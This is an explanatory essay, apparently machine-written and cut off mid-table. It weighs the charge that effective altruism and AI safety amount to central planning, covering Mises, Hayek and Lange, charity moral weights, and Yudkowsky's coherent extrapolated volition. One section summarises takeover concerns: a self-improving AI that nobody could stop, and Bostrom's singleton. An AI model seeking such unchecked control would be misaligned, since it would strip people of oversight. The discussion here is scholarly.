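# Effective altruism and AI safety as central planning: the criticism and the replies

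## What effective altruism, AI safety and central planning are

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, and act on what they find. A writer in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, describes it as "a voluntary form of central planning". In the writer's account, a few philosophers and charity evaluators choose the causes, donors follow their recommendations, and the system has the same faults as other planning schemes.

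Critics have since extended the charge from charity to artificial intelligence (AI). In the AI safety movement, researchers, funders and campaigners work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and parts of the movement have drawn money and ideas from EA. In September 2026, after several leading figures in the AI industry called for slower development, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). In a memo the same month, the White House attacked EA as alarmist, globalist and cultish, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026).

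### What effective altruists do

William MacAskill, one of the Oxford philosophers who founded effective altruism, splits it into two projects. The first is research into "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources", as quoted by Giving Compass, and the second is using the findings to improve the world. He tentatively understands the good in "impartial welfarist terms", which means roughly that the good depends on how well lives go, and that a gain of a given size counts the same whoever enjoys it. He writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that he does not intend the definition to describe a fundamental aspect of morality.

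The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, lists four principles. Scope sensitivity means paying attention to how much good an action does, since some do a hundred times as much as others. Impartiality means not giving people extra weight merely because they live nearby or resemble the giver, and it extends to animals and future generations. A "scout mindset" means being ready to change one's mind on the evidence. The fourth principle is recognising trade-offs, because a dollar spent on one cause can't be spent on another. Anyone who applies these principles when trying to help others takes part in effective altruism, whichever cause they choose and however much they give.

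Charity evaluation is the oldest part of the work. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two financial professionals, quit their jobs in 2007 to launch GiveWell, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP. GiveWell's researchers estimate cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the average cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets at about $5,500, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one, roughly 180 times as much. More than 150,000 donors have used GiveWell's research to give over $2 billion, saving an estimated 340,000 lives.

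That comparison is between lives and lives. To compare a charity that saves lives with one that raises incomes, an evaluator also needs moral weights, numbers that set how much one benefit is worth relative to the other. Effective altruists often start by counting all human lives as equal. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* grants that this sounds right, but objects that the method assumes there is an objective way to weigh benefits to different people.

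Effective altruists choose between causes before they choose between charities. They look for problems that are large, neglected by others and tractable, meaning that money and effort can make a difference. In their introduction, they argue for pandemic prevention by comparing deaths with spending. Terrorism killed around 500,000 people in fifty years and COVID-19 killed over 21 million, yet the United States spent about $280 billion a year on counterterrorism over the last decade and spends around $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics. The same reasoning led some of them to focus on farm animals, since American pet shelters receive around $5 billion a year and campaigns against factory farming receive $97 million.

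This sorting applies to people as well as money. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people on which careers do the most good. In its early years, the movement steered many recruits towards finance and consulting so that they could give their salaries away. Large grants come mainly from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2016 it became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies how governments should respond to pandemics.

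### How part of the movement turned to AI

EA began with a concern about poverty. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. In 2009 MacAskill and fellow philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can to encourage people to donate at least 10 percent of their income to fight global poverty.

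Effective altruists took up AI safety partly because they favor neglected causes. A few thousand researchers work on AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems further human values even when they match or exceed human abilities, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making the systems more powerful. Another reason was longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If future people count as much as living ones, and there may be vastly more of them, then even a small chance of human extinction matters a great deal.

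Much of the worry about AI came from rationalism, a neighbouring community. According to The Standard, rationalism shares many members with EA and formed online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership in 2014. Funding followed, and Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

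Effective altruists also helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology, according to *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted in Hindustan Times. The editorial adds that effective altruists have probably sped AI up by founding more competing laboratories.

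### Where the movements overlap and where they part

Critics often group these communities together. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) calls the whole rationalist community the "EA formation" and traces it to a blog from 2006 or 2007. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined a broader label, TESCREAL, an acronym for seven beliefs and communities common in Silicon Valley, including rationalism, EA and longtermism.

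Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that holding one of these positions does not commit a person to the others. Rationalism is a community of people who want to make better decisions and form truer beliefs, and it does not require them to give money away. Longtermism is an ethical view that a person can hold without joining any community. Some effective altruists accept the arguments about AI but reject much of the futurism around them. Others spend their careers working to prevent engineered pandemics and donate a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets.

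Concern about AI does not depend on longtermism. Brennan points out that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it long before 2100, so the lives at stake include their own. Torres considers longtermism deeply harmful but still supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it. He told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but he concedes that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. Olvera, a participant in the movement, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many members, including some who work on AI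 safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

People in AI safety want incompatible things, too. Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite pause in AI research. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models, and in September 2026 he urged companies to pace their development, as The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* recounts. Amodei says he is not part of EA, although many people close to him are. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell.

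### What central planning is

The economist Friedrich Hayek observed in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that all economic activity involves planning, so the dispute is over who does it. He defined central planning as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan". Competition, in his terms, is planning by many separate people, who adjust to one another through prices. He placed monopoly, where an organised industry plans for itself, halfway between the two.

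Four features make up the idea, and the Soviet economy illustrates each.

- **One allocator.** A single authority decides where resources go. Gosplan, the Soviet State Planning Committee, drew up plans that told the industrial ministries, and through them the factories, what to make and which materials they would get. A factory that needed steel applied for an allocation; it could not simply shop around for a supplier.
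- **One scale of value.** The authority ranks every use of resources by its own priorities, in place of the many different priorities of buyers and sellers. The first five-year plan, which began in 1928, put heavy industry ahead of clothing and housing for the whole country.
- **Compulsion.** People cannot decline to take part. From 1929 the state forced peasants to hand over land and livestock to collective farms, and a decree of June 1940 made it a crime for workers to leave their jobs without permission.
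- **No corrective signal from the people affected.** Those whom the plan serves badly cannot change it by taking their custom elsewhere, withdrawing their money or voting the planners out. A Soviet shoe factory could meet its output target with shoes that nobody wanted to buy. Planners recognised the fault, and a reform of 1965 made sales a main target.

Even the Soviet Union did not have these features in full. Peasants sold food from private plots at market prices, and factory managers traded favours to get parts they should have received under the plan. An institution can have each feature to a greater or lesser degree, and it can have one without the rest.

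Regulation is compulsory. A building code, for example, binds every builder under threat of a fine, but owners still decide whether to build, what to build and what to charge. Regulation is harder to distinguish from central planning when officials fix quantities or must approve each project, because they then begin to allocate resources.

A philanthropist also allocates resources, but only her own money, and other donors remain free to back other causes. She may well use a single scale of value, but nobody else has to adopt it. Philanthropy comes closest to planning in lacking the signal that customers send when they stop paying for a product they dislike. A family that receives a free bednet has no payment to withdraw. Donors can send a signal of their own by giving less, and the City Journal writer credits early American charities with heeding it when they strayed from their missions.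 But a charity may learn little from a donor's displeasure about what its recipients think.

Inside a firm, managers move staff and parts between departments by instruction, without using prices, which looks like planning on a small scale. But the firm still has to buy and sell in a market. Its workers can resign, its customers can leave, and it can go bankrupt. Hayek noted that even a large mechanised plant relies on the surrounding market for unexpected needs, such as roof tiles and stationery.

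The City Journal article uses the word "voluntary", so its comparison leaves out compulsion. Other critics include compulsion, which makes their accusation a different one.

### Four charges under one name

Critics who liken EA or AI safety to central planning make at least four charges, often together. Within a few lines, The Economist's editorial moves from the margins of error in effective altruists' calculations, to the danger of their "anointing" themselves as central planners, to Lenin's belief that intellectuals who had mastered Marxism understood workers' interests better than workers did. Miscalculating, disregarding other people's opinions and seeking power are separate faults, and someone could be guilty of any one without the others.

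The City Journal writer argues that planners lack knowledge, and that effective altruists "have no more insight into the world's complexities than does anyone else". This draws on what economists call the knowledge problem, Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to allocate resources is dispersed, local and partly unspoken, so no planner can have all of it. The criticism could apply even to a modest planner who forces nobody to do anything.

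A second charge is that experts override ordinary judgement. Artdaily's *The case for a less effective altruism* contains the phrase "the hubris of technocracy". Technocracy is rule or allocation by experts who rely on formal methods and have little accountability to the people affected. On this charge, experts might have their facts right and still do wrong by giving other people no say.

In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Shyam Sankar (2026), chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, calls the people in EA who predict an AI disaster a "Leninist vanguard". In Lenin's theory, a vanguard is a disciplined minority that claims superior insight into history and leads everyone else. Sankar disputes the minority's right to lead, which a correct forecast about AI would not by itself establish.

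The remaining criticism is that AI regulation puts an industry under government command. A commentator at Townhall accuses effective altruists of "justifying government control" through central planning. Whether this is true of a given AI bill depends on what the bill would compel companies to do, not on GiveWell's estimates or whether the bill's sponsors have heard of EA.

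## The argument that expert-guided charity lacks the knowledge it needs

The knowledge problem comes from a dispute about planning industrial production. In 1920, socialists held power in Russia, and the philosopher Otto Neurath wanted planners to calculate in physical quantities instead of money. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises replied that such planners could not allocate resources rationally. His article opened the socialist calculation debate, which ran through the 1930s and 1940s and has never quite ended. Critics of effective altruism rely on the conclusions of Mises's side, but how far those conclusions apply to a charity evaluator depends on the arguments behind them.

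### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a community that owns every mine, factory and railway. Its members receive coupons for consumer goods and can swap them with one another. If smokers will give five cigarettes for a cigar, the authorities can see how people value the two, and treating a cigar as worth only three cigarettes would cheat the cigarette smokers. Consumer goods therefore have something like prices, but coal, steel and machine tools have none because the community owns them all and never sells them.

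Suppose the authorities are considering a new railway. They can list what it would use up, in tonnes of iron and hours of labour, and what it would save in cheaper transport. But they can't subtract one from the other without a common unit. A private railway company would use money. The price it pays for iron reflects what other firms would pay for it, so if the line can't cover its costs, somebody else probably has a better use for the materials. Mises concluded that planners would have only vague estimates.

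The economists Peter Boettke and Virgil Storr give a simpler example in their foreword to Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). Even if platinum made a technically better house than brick, its price would deter any builder, because platinum has far more valuable uses. A planner could avoid such an obvious mistake without prices, but common sense would not be enough to decide the countless closer choices.

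Some Marxists proposed to count hours of labour instead. Mises answered with an example of two goods, P and Q, made from a raw material that takes an hour of labour per unit to produce. P needs two units of the material and eight hours of direct work, while Q needs one unit and nine hours. Both take ten hours in total, so counting labour hours would value them equally, even though P uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

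Mises made two concessions that matter for charity. The first is that a state enterprise inside a market economy can calculate, since it buys its supplies at market prices. The second is that money can't measure everything. If a waterworks would spoil a waterfall, the engineer planning it can enter the lost beauty in the accounts only as lost tourism. People have to weigh beauty, health or honour against material goods directly, and Mises thought they could do so rationally, whether they lived under socialism or alone on Robinson Crusoe's island.

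The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that planners could find the right prices as markets do, by trial and error. Consumers would still buy what they liked. A Central Planning Board would announce a price for every input, and the managers of state firms would follow two rules: use the cheapest combination of inputs at those prices, and expand output until the cost of making one more unit equals its price. If the Board set steel at 100 a tonne and managers ordered ten million tonnes when the mills had made only nine million, the Board would raise the price to 110. The higher price would lead some managers to switch to timber and the mills to make more steel, and the Board would keep adjusting it until orders matched output.

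Robert Heilbroner, an American socialist who studied economics in the 1930s, remembered how convincing this seemed. In his summary, which Boettke, Candela and Truitt quote in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, the Board only had to watch its warehouses, cutting prices when stocks rose and raising them when stocks fell. Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the problem, and suggested that a future planning board put up a statue of him. Most economists thought Lange had won the debate.

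In 1940 Hayek first raised a practical objection, that managers with none of their own money at stake might choose badly or cheat, and the state would need many inspectors to redo their calculations and catch them. In his 1945 essay he went further and argued that the necessary information could never reach a planning board. Much of it is what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of a flat that will be free for a month. Nobody can send this knowledge to the board as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision.

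Prices let people act on such knowledge without sharing it. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a mine closes. The price rises and tin users economise, though hardly any of them know why it rose. Makers of substitutes then face more demand, and the adjustment spreads. Even a single mind that had all the data would need something similar, a number for each resource that sums up its importance relative to everything else. Hayek called these numbers "rates of equivalence", and he complained that Lange's side treated the data behind them as already known.

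The American economist Don Lavoie, who reopened the debate in 1985, made the same complaint. Fred Taylor, an early market socialist, had assumed that planners could use tables showing the value of each input. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2012), a free-market economics site, Lavoie replied that the problem is easy to solve if the tables already contain the knowledge that competitive bidding puts into prices. He argued that prices are informative because rivals disagree about the future and stake money on their guesses, so a planning board that set a price for steel without that bidding couldn't know whether the price was any good.

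Lavoie also extended the argument to partial planning. In a companion book, which Econlib quotes at length, he argued that a government that uses subsidies or tariffs to steer an industry can't foresee how everyone else will react. He said private firms can't foresee this either, but they have to persuade others to cooperate with their plans by offering something in return, while a government can force them.

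Opinion moved towards Mises as the Soviet bloc collapsed, and in 1990 Heilbroner announced that Mises had been right. Opinion has since moved back somewhat. Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises, acknowledge that several scholars have disputed Lavoie's account since 2010, some because computers can now handle problems that planners in the 1930s could not solve.

### From factories to charities

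The City Journal writer applies the argument to charitable giving and adds that because effective altruists back so few causes, their wrong guesses do more harm.

Following a single adviser who errs as often as individual donors makes the result more of a gamble, but it doesn't increase the average loss. Suppose 100 donors give $1,000 each, and each has a 30% chance of choosing a useless charity. If they choose independently, they will waste about $30,000. If they all follow one adviser who errs just as often, they have a 70% chance of wasting nothing and a 30% chance of wasting the whole $100,000, which is again $30,000 on average. If the adviser errs only 10% of the time, the average loss falls to $10,000. The criticism therefore depends heavily on the claim that effective altruists have no special insight, which the City Journal writer asserts without examining any of GiveWell's estimates.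 The calculation does leave out one disadvantage of concentration, which is that nobody learns how other charities would have done if everyone backs the same one.

The writer's alternative is the kind of experiment Americans carried out before the Civil War, when they incorporated, by the writer's count, over 15,000 nonprofit associations by special statute. These associations had to prove themselves to donors, so blind and orphaned pupils gave concerts and speeches, and asylums admitted visitors. Associations that lost their donors reformed, declined or passed their funds to a better one.

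Most of these signals came from donors. A donor at a concert by blind children could tell that their school taught music well, but not whether the children would rather have learned a trade. One of the writer's examples is closer to a market. An association ran a marketplace where widows sold handicrafts, and it was funded partly by small commissions, so it would have lost income if widows had stopped coming or shoppers had stopped buying. A society funded by its members' dues has a similar check if the members are also the people it helps. Charities for distant strangers can't easily copy either arrangement, whether or not an effective altruist recommends them.

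*The Problem with the Effective Altruism Campaign*, a 2019 Quillette essay, puts more weight on local knowledge. The essayist approves of comparing charities and praises the seven that MacAskill recommended in *Doing Good Better*, but objects to asking thousands or millions of people, with different skills and experience, to redirect their time and money to those seven. Nobody can know what would be lost when they stopped doing other things. The essayist's example is Bob Woodson, who grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and helped set up "violence-free zones" in dangerous schools. Woodson reported that gang incidents at one Dallas high school fell from 34 to one over two years, and at another from 113 to zero. His case raises the question of whether he would have done more good working for a malaria charity.

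Woodson's usefulness came from relationships in particular neighbourhoods, which is the sort of knowledge Hayek had in mind. But the example is about how Woodson should spend his life, and most donors are in a different position. A stranger with $1,000 to give doesn't know those neighbourhoods and needs another way to judge the programme. The essayist cites counts of gang incidents. A charity evaluator would begin the same way, but would also ask what happened at similar schools without the programme.

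The essay's argument about scale is stronger. An estimate of what a donation will achieve may be sound for the next $1,000 but badly wrong for the next billion, when the places most in need already have nets and other charities have lost their staff. An evaluator has to revise its estimates as the money arrives. One of the seven charities, GiveDirectly, fits Hayek's advice rather well because it gives poor people cash and they decide what to buy.

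In his 2022 notes on effective altruism, the physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that the movement in practice is too centralised and too focused on absolute advantage. A person has an absolute advantage in a job if she does it better than other people, and a comparative advantage if she gives up less than they would by doing it. A surgeon may keep better accounts than her bookkeeper, but she should still operate, because an hour of bookkeeping takes an hour away from surgery. In a labour market, her pay gives her a reason to do so. A list of the world's most important problems lacks this correction. If everyone who reads it heads for the top item, some of them will leave work at which they were hard to replace.

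Nielsen rejected only part of the movement's approach. He thought markets often do better at supplying private goods, which one person uses at a time, while effective altruists probably do better than many existing institutions at supplying some public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Pandemic prevention is a fair example. Bednets are largely private goods, so on this view a market should supply them well, but many of the families who most need them can't afford them. The movement's early advice to earn a high salary and donate it was, if anything, based on comparative advantage, because a talented banker could fund several health workers instead of becoming a mediocre one.

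In January 2024, the economist Pierre Lemieux made a more basic objection on Econlib, arguing that effective altruists add up gains to different people even though nobody can observe how much satisfaction one person gets and compare it with another's. He concluded that any total rests on the "say-so" of whoever does the adding. When a reader replied that GiveWell only tries to save lives cheaply, Lemieux asked whether it should save an 80-year-old or a 30-year-old.

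Lemieux's objection may also apply to his own recommendation that altruists fight for free trade. He describes the opponents of free trade as special interests and relatively rich workers. Freer trade leaves some of those workers worse off, so anyone who calls promoting it altruism has judged, on their own authority, that the gains to other people matter more. Still, he is right that the numbers need a source, and a calculation shows how much depends on them.

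### Bednets, cash and the choice of weights

Effective altruists estimate that it costs about $5,500 to save a child's life with bednets. Suppose a cash charity can double one poor person's income for a year for $550, including running costs. (The $550 and the weights below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Then $5,500 could either save one child's life or provide ten years of doubled income, spread over one or more people.

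Those two results have no common unit, much like the iron and labour in Mises's railway. To rank the charities, an evaluator needs a moral weight, *w*, which here is the number of years of doubled income worth as much as one child's life. If one year of doubled income costs *c*, a dollar spent on bednets does *w* × *c* / 5,500 times as much good as a dollar given as cash. When *c* is $550, the two do equal good if *w* is 10, so an evaluator who sets *w* higher will recommend bednets and one who sets it lower will recommend cash.

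New evidence can also change the result. Suppose new trials show that cash does three times as much good as the evaluator had believed, perhaps because recipients spend it at their neighbours' shops. The table gives the value of $5,500 in years of doubled income.

| Weight on one child's life (*w*) | Bednets | Cash, first estimate | Cash, after the new trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
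| 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 30 |

The evaluator who chose a weight of 5 recommends cash both before and after the trials, and the one who chose 100 recommends bednets both times. Only the evaluator who chose 20 changes the recommendation because of the new evidence. The others could accept every figure in the trials and still disagree, and more research on malaria wouldn't settle it, because they differ over how much a life is worth compared with a better income.

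Real evaluations need more weights than this. Someone has to decide whether saving a baby counts as much as saving an adult, and whether doubling a very poor person's income counts for more than doubling a slightly less poor person's. But many useful comparisons need almost no weights. If one charity protects a child for half of what another spends in a similar district, a donor can prefer it whatever *w* is. Weights matter most when evaluators compare different kinds of benefits, which is also where effective altruists claim to offer something that older charity ratings did not.

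Like one of Hayek's rates of equivalence, a moral weight lets an allocator compare different uses of a dollar without thinking through every consequence afresh. But in a market, the relative price of tin and steel comes from bids by people who want them, whereas an evaluator chooses the relative weight of lives and income. The evaluator may consult donors, philosophers or surveys of the recipients, but no recipient can change the weight by refusing to buy. Lavoie's criticism of Taylor's valuation tables has some force here. An allocator who has the right weights can calculate the rest, but the calculation can't show whether the weights are right.

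The comparison with a planned economy fails on costs, however. A bednet charity buys nets and fuel at market prices and hires staff who could work elsewhere, so it knows what its work costs in terms of other things people want. Mises said a socialist railway planner could not know this. By his reasoning, the charity is like a state enterprise that can calculate because it operates within a market economy. It has no price for its results, but health is one of the goods Mises said money could not measure anyway.

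### Which replies answer the knowledge point

Defenders of effective altruism often reply that giving is voluntary. One reader told Lemieux that GiveWell advises people who broadly share its values on where their money might do the most good, and nobody has to agree. This fully answers the charge of compulsion, since by Lavoie's distinction GiveWell only persuades. But people can volunteer to follow an ill-informed plan, so the reply does not show that GiveWell's recommendations are good. Voluntary giving bears on the knowledge problem only indirectly, because donors will stop giving over mistakes they can see, but a donor in Boston may never hear that the nets in a village were the wrong size.

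A better reply to the knowledge argument is that the poorest recipients send few price signals. Prices reflect what people want only as far as they can pay. If two families would each give up half a year's income to protect a child from malaria, but one earns $600 a year and the other $60,000, a seller will see bids of $300 and $30,000, though the parents care equally. Prices therefore can't show a donor how to rank the needs of people who can barely bid, and a donor who relies on prices instead of GiveWell is not much better informed.

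This reply weakens the contrast with markets without showing that evaluators have the missing knowledge. It also suggests giving people money and letting them bid, a remedy Hayek's followers might like. Free goods can even remove price information that existed before. If some families in a district were already buying nets, a charity that hands them out will take customers from the local shop, which may make it harder to tell who valued a net and at what price. Field trials, which have tested both cash and free nets, are the way to find out how often this happens.

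Charity lacked reliable feedback before effective altruism too. People who eat at a church's soup kitchen don't pay for their meals either, so they can't stop paying if the meals are bad. Effective altruism therefore didn't create the problem, which undercuts much of the City Journal writer's case for the old associations. But the problem remains, and distance probably makes it worse. A volunteer at the soup kitchen can see people leave their food, while an evaluator overseas learns about such things only if somebody thinks to measure them.

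Another reply comes from Hayek, who did not think local knowledge was the only kind that counts. He allowed that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, although choosing the experts is a problem of its own. Whether insecticide on a net kills mosquitoes, and how many child deaths that prevents across a region, are scientific questions. A mother knows a great deal about her household that no researcher does, but she can't tell from her own children's health how much a net lowers the risk of death, because most children survive with or without one. Researchers can find out by comparing thousands of families. A sensible charity still relies on its local staff to learn which houses have children, who sleeps where and whether the nets will fit over the beds.

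Julius Krein, the editor of the journal *American Affairs*, goes further in American Compass' *Planning for When the Market Cannot*. He argues that planners have never needed perfect information, and that Taiwan had no visible advantage in making semiconductors until its government created the industry. He also thinks Hayek exaggerated what prices achieve, because a firm that buys tin needs to know why the price has risen. If the cause is temporary, the firm can insure itself against price swings, but if a mine has run out, it may have to redesign its product around another metal. Krein thinks planning is most useful where investors can't see a profit or have no interest in the goal.

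His list of industries includes only successes, so it shows that planning without full knowledge can work but is weak evidence of how often it does. Still, the argument applies to malaria nets better than to most of his own cases, because the families at risk offer investors little profit and researchers can check whether deaths fall. It applies much less well to problems where success would be hard to observe. Krein concedes that a government free from market discipline can keep funding ideological fantasies indefinitely. A foundation with a large endowment has much the same freedom, and if it funds work against a catastrophe, it might go decades without learning whether its money made any difference.

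This knowledge doesn't give experts authority over how to weigh one outcome against another. A malaria researcher can estimate how many children a thousand nets will save, and an economist can estimate how a cash grant affects income, but neither has special knowledge of how much income a poor family would give up for a lower risk of losing a child. Hayek wrote that the relative importance of people's ends is something "only these individuals know". Some evaluators have tried asking poor families, but they must still decide how far the families' answers should override a donor's own view of what a life is worth.

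## Whether an aligned superintelligence would be a central planner

A charity evaluator chooses moral weights for a tiny share of the world's spending. Some early writers on AI safety took on the same problem for the whole world. They expected a single AI system to become far more capable than any person or government, and asked which values its builders should give it. Critics regard this as a planner's goal because one authority would apply one set of values to everybody. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle whether such a planner could succeed where Gosplan failed.

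The early writers concentrated on a single system because they thought AI might learn to improve itself. Muehlhauser and Helm summarised the worry that a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than humans that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals, which might be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. This reasoning begins with a forecast that one agent may end up in control. Somebody can accept that forecast, and want the agent to have good values, without liking the idea of one agent being in control.

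### Coherent extrapolated volition and the singleton

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known proposal for those values, distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, while his volition is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

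Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all of humanity. An AI would predict what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where the predicted wishes agree and leave options open where they don't.

Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, settled wish among 10 percent of people might outweigh a confused preference among 60 percent. Yudkowsky also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer people towards one. If its predictions became too uncertain or contradictory, the AI should call a programmer or shut down. He intended CEV as a starting procedure, not a permanent government, and humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace it with a constitution,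 a different AI or nothing at all. He revised the essay while writing it, and by the end he was no longer sure that the starting procedure should include his rules about agreement.

Such a system might bring about a "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. Bostrom stressed that a singleton could contain many independent people with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and might do little more than guarantee security.

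Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races and other contests that no country can safely quit on its own. But he warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, some of its people can emigrate, other countries may overtake it, and their success can inspire reformers. A singleton has no neighbours to provide these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom still considered it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

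The definition of a singleton therefore includes compulsion but not allocating goods such as steel and shoes. A singleton that kept the peace and left people to trade would do less planning than many existing governments.

CEV comes closer to planning. It would combine everybody's wishes into one result, and Yudkowsky accepted that the result could bind people who disagreed, a danger he called "a tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He answered that giving each person a separate extrapolation would require the programmers to fix the rules for how individuals affect one another, with no later chance to correct them. He hoped the AI would set a few background rules that people could learn and understand, and "not optimize every detail of individual lives", whereas Gosplan planned details such as the production of shoes.

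CEV differs most from Soviet planning in how it would handle complaints. It would take complaints into account before anyone made them, because "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". The AI would rely on a forecast of people's objections, so a bad forecast could leave them worse off than Soviet shoppers with a bad shoe factory. Yudkowsky distrusted such forecasts when humans make them. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's volition better than Fred does. He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligence, since humans predict one another poorly and have evolved a tendency to meddle.

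### Whether people's values would agree

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) connect CEV to the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would eventually agree on a single set of values. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They doubt the axiom because people still disagree when they have more education, information and time to think. Cultures differ, for example, over whether a fair division is equal or based on need, effort or rank. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which work without agreement on values.

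This criticism is partly mistaken. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that morality has a grand unifying theory, and he designed CEV to hold back where wishes diverge. A reference entry on the rationalist forum LessWrong, also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains that "coherent" does not mean that extrapolated wishes will necessarily cohere. But if they mostly don't, a cautious AI would do very little, and CEV would give little guidance on what a superintelligence should do.

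Leibo and colleagues have a better objection, which Yudkowsky's caution does not answer. CEV gives a person's idealised wishes priority over the ones she expresses, and treats the difference as error. They think any attempt to put a single idealised vision into practice risks becoming coercive, because it makes the views that don't fit look illegitimate. One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows the difficulty. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who agree to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity because they expect better-informed people to embrace Islam. Yudkowsky, a self-described atheist, would agree to the same procedure with different expectations, so at least one side would be badly surprised. He considered letting a "Last Judge" review the predicted outcome and veto it, but worried that the same rule would have given people in the past a veto over moral progress, since an American of 1800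 might have rejected the America of 2000.

The disagreements we observe among actual people can't settle what idealised people would want, and nobody has observed an idealised person. This seems to favour the critics in practice, because someone who loses out under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could not check whether the extrapolation was right.

Leibo and colleagues also apply the point to preventing human extinction, a goal whose importance they accept. They argue that turning this goal into policy requires people to decide which sacrifices are acceptable in the meantime and who must make them, and that people will disagree about both.

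The computer scientist Jaron Lanier is more interested in who gains. *The Myth Of AI* compares belief in AI to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a deity when their work really serves an elite. For example, translators supply the text that automatic translation depends on, but the money goes to whoever runs the computers. Lanier has also written an essay with the economist Glen Weyl that treats AI as an ideology. The religion comparison concerns existing businesses, so it does not show that CEV would favour its builders, but people would still own and operate the computers that ran any such system.

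Yudkowsky answered the charge that he wanted to impose his own values by writing in 2004 that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called himself "strongly individualistic" and said his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. But he conceded that the programmers' choice of a starting procedure could have a huge effect on humanity's future, and that leaving decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

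### Planning as a linear programme

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how a planner with complete information could find the best plan. Suppose an economy makes *n* goods from *m* resources. The planner chooses the quantities *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ that maximise

*v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *v* is the value of one unit of a good. For every resource, the total amount that goes into all the goods must not exceed the stock. This is a linear programme, because the ten-thousandth towel uses as much cotton, and counts for as much, as the first.

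A hypothetical mill has 100 kilos of cotton and 80 hours of labour. A sheet needs two kilos and one hour, and a towel needs one kilo and one hour. If the planners value a sheet at 5 points and a towel at 4, their best plan is 20 sheets and 60 towels, which uses up both resources and scores 340. With one more hour of labour, they could make 19 sheets and 62 towels and score 343. A resource's shadow price is how much the best possible score rises when the planners have one more unit of it, so the shadow price of labour here is 3 points an hour.

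Shadow prices are the common unit that the railway planner in Mises's example lacked. But they depend on the values that the planners started with:

| Value of a sheet | Value of a towel | Best plan | Shadow price of a kilo of cotton | Shadow price of an hour of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 sheets, 60 towels | 1 | 3 |
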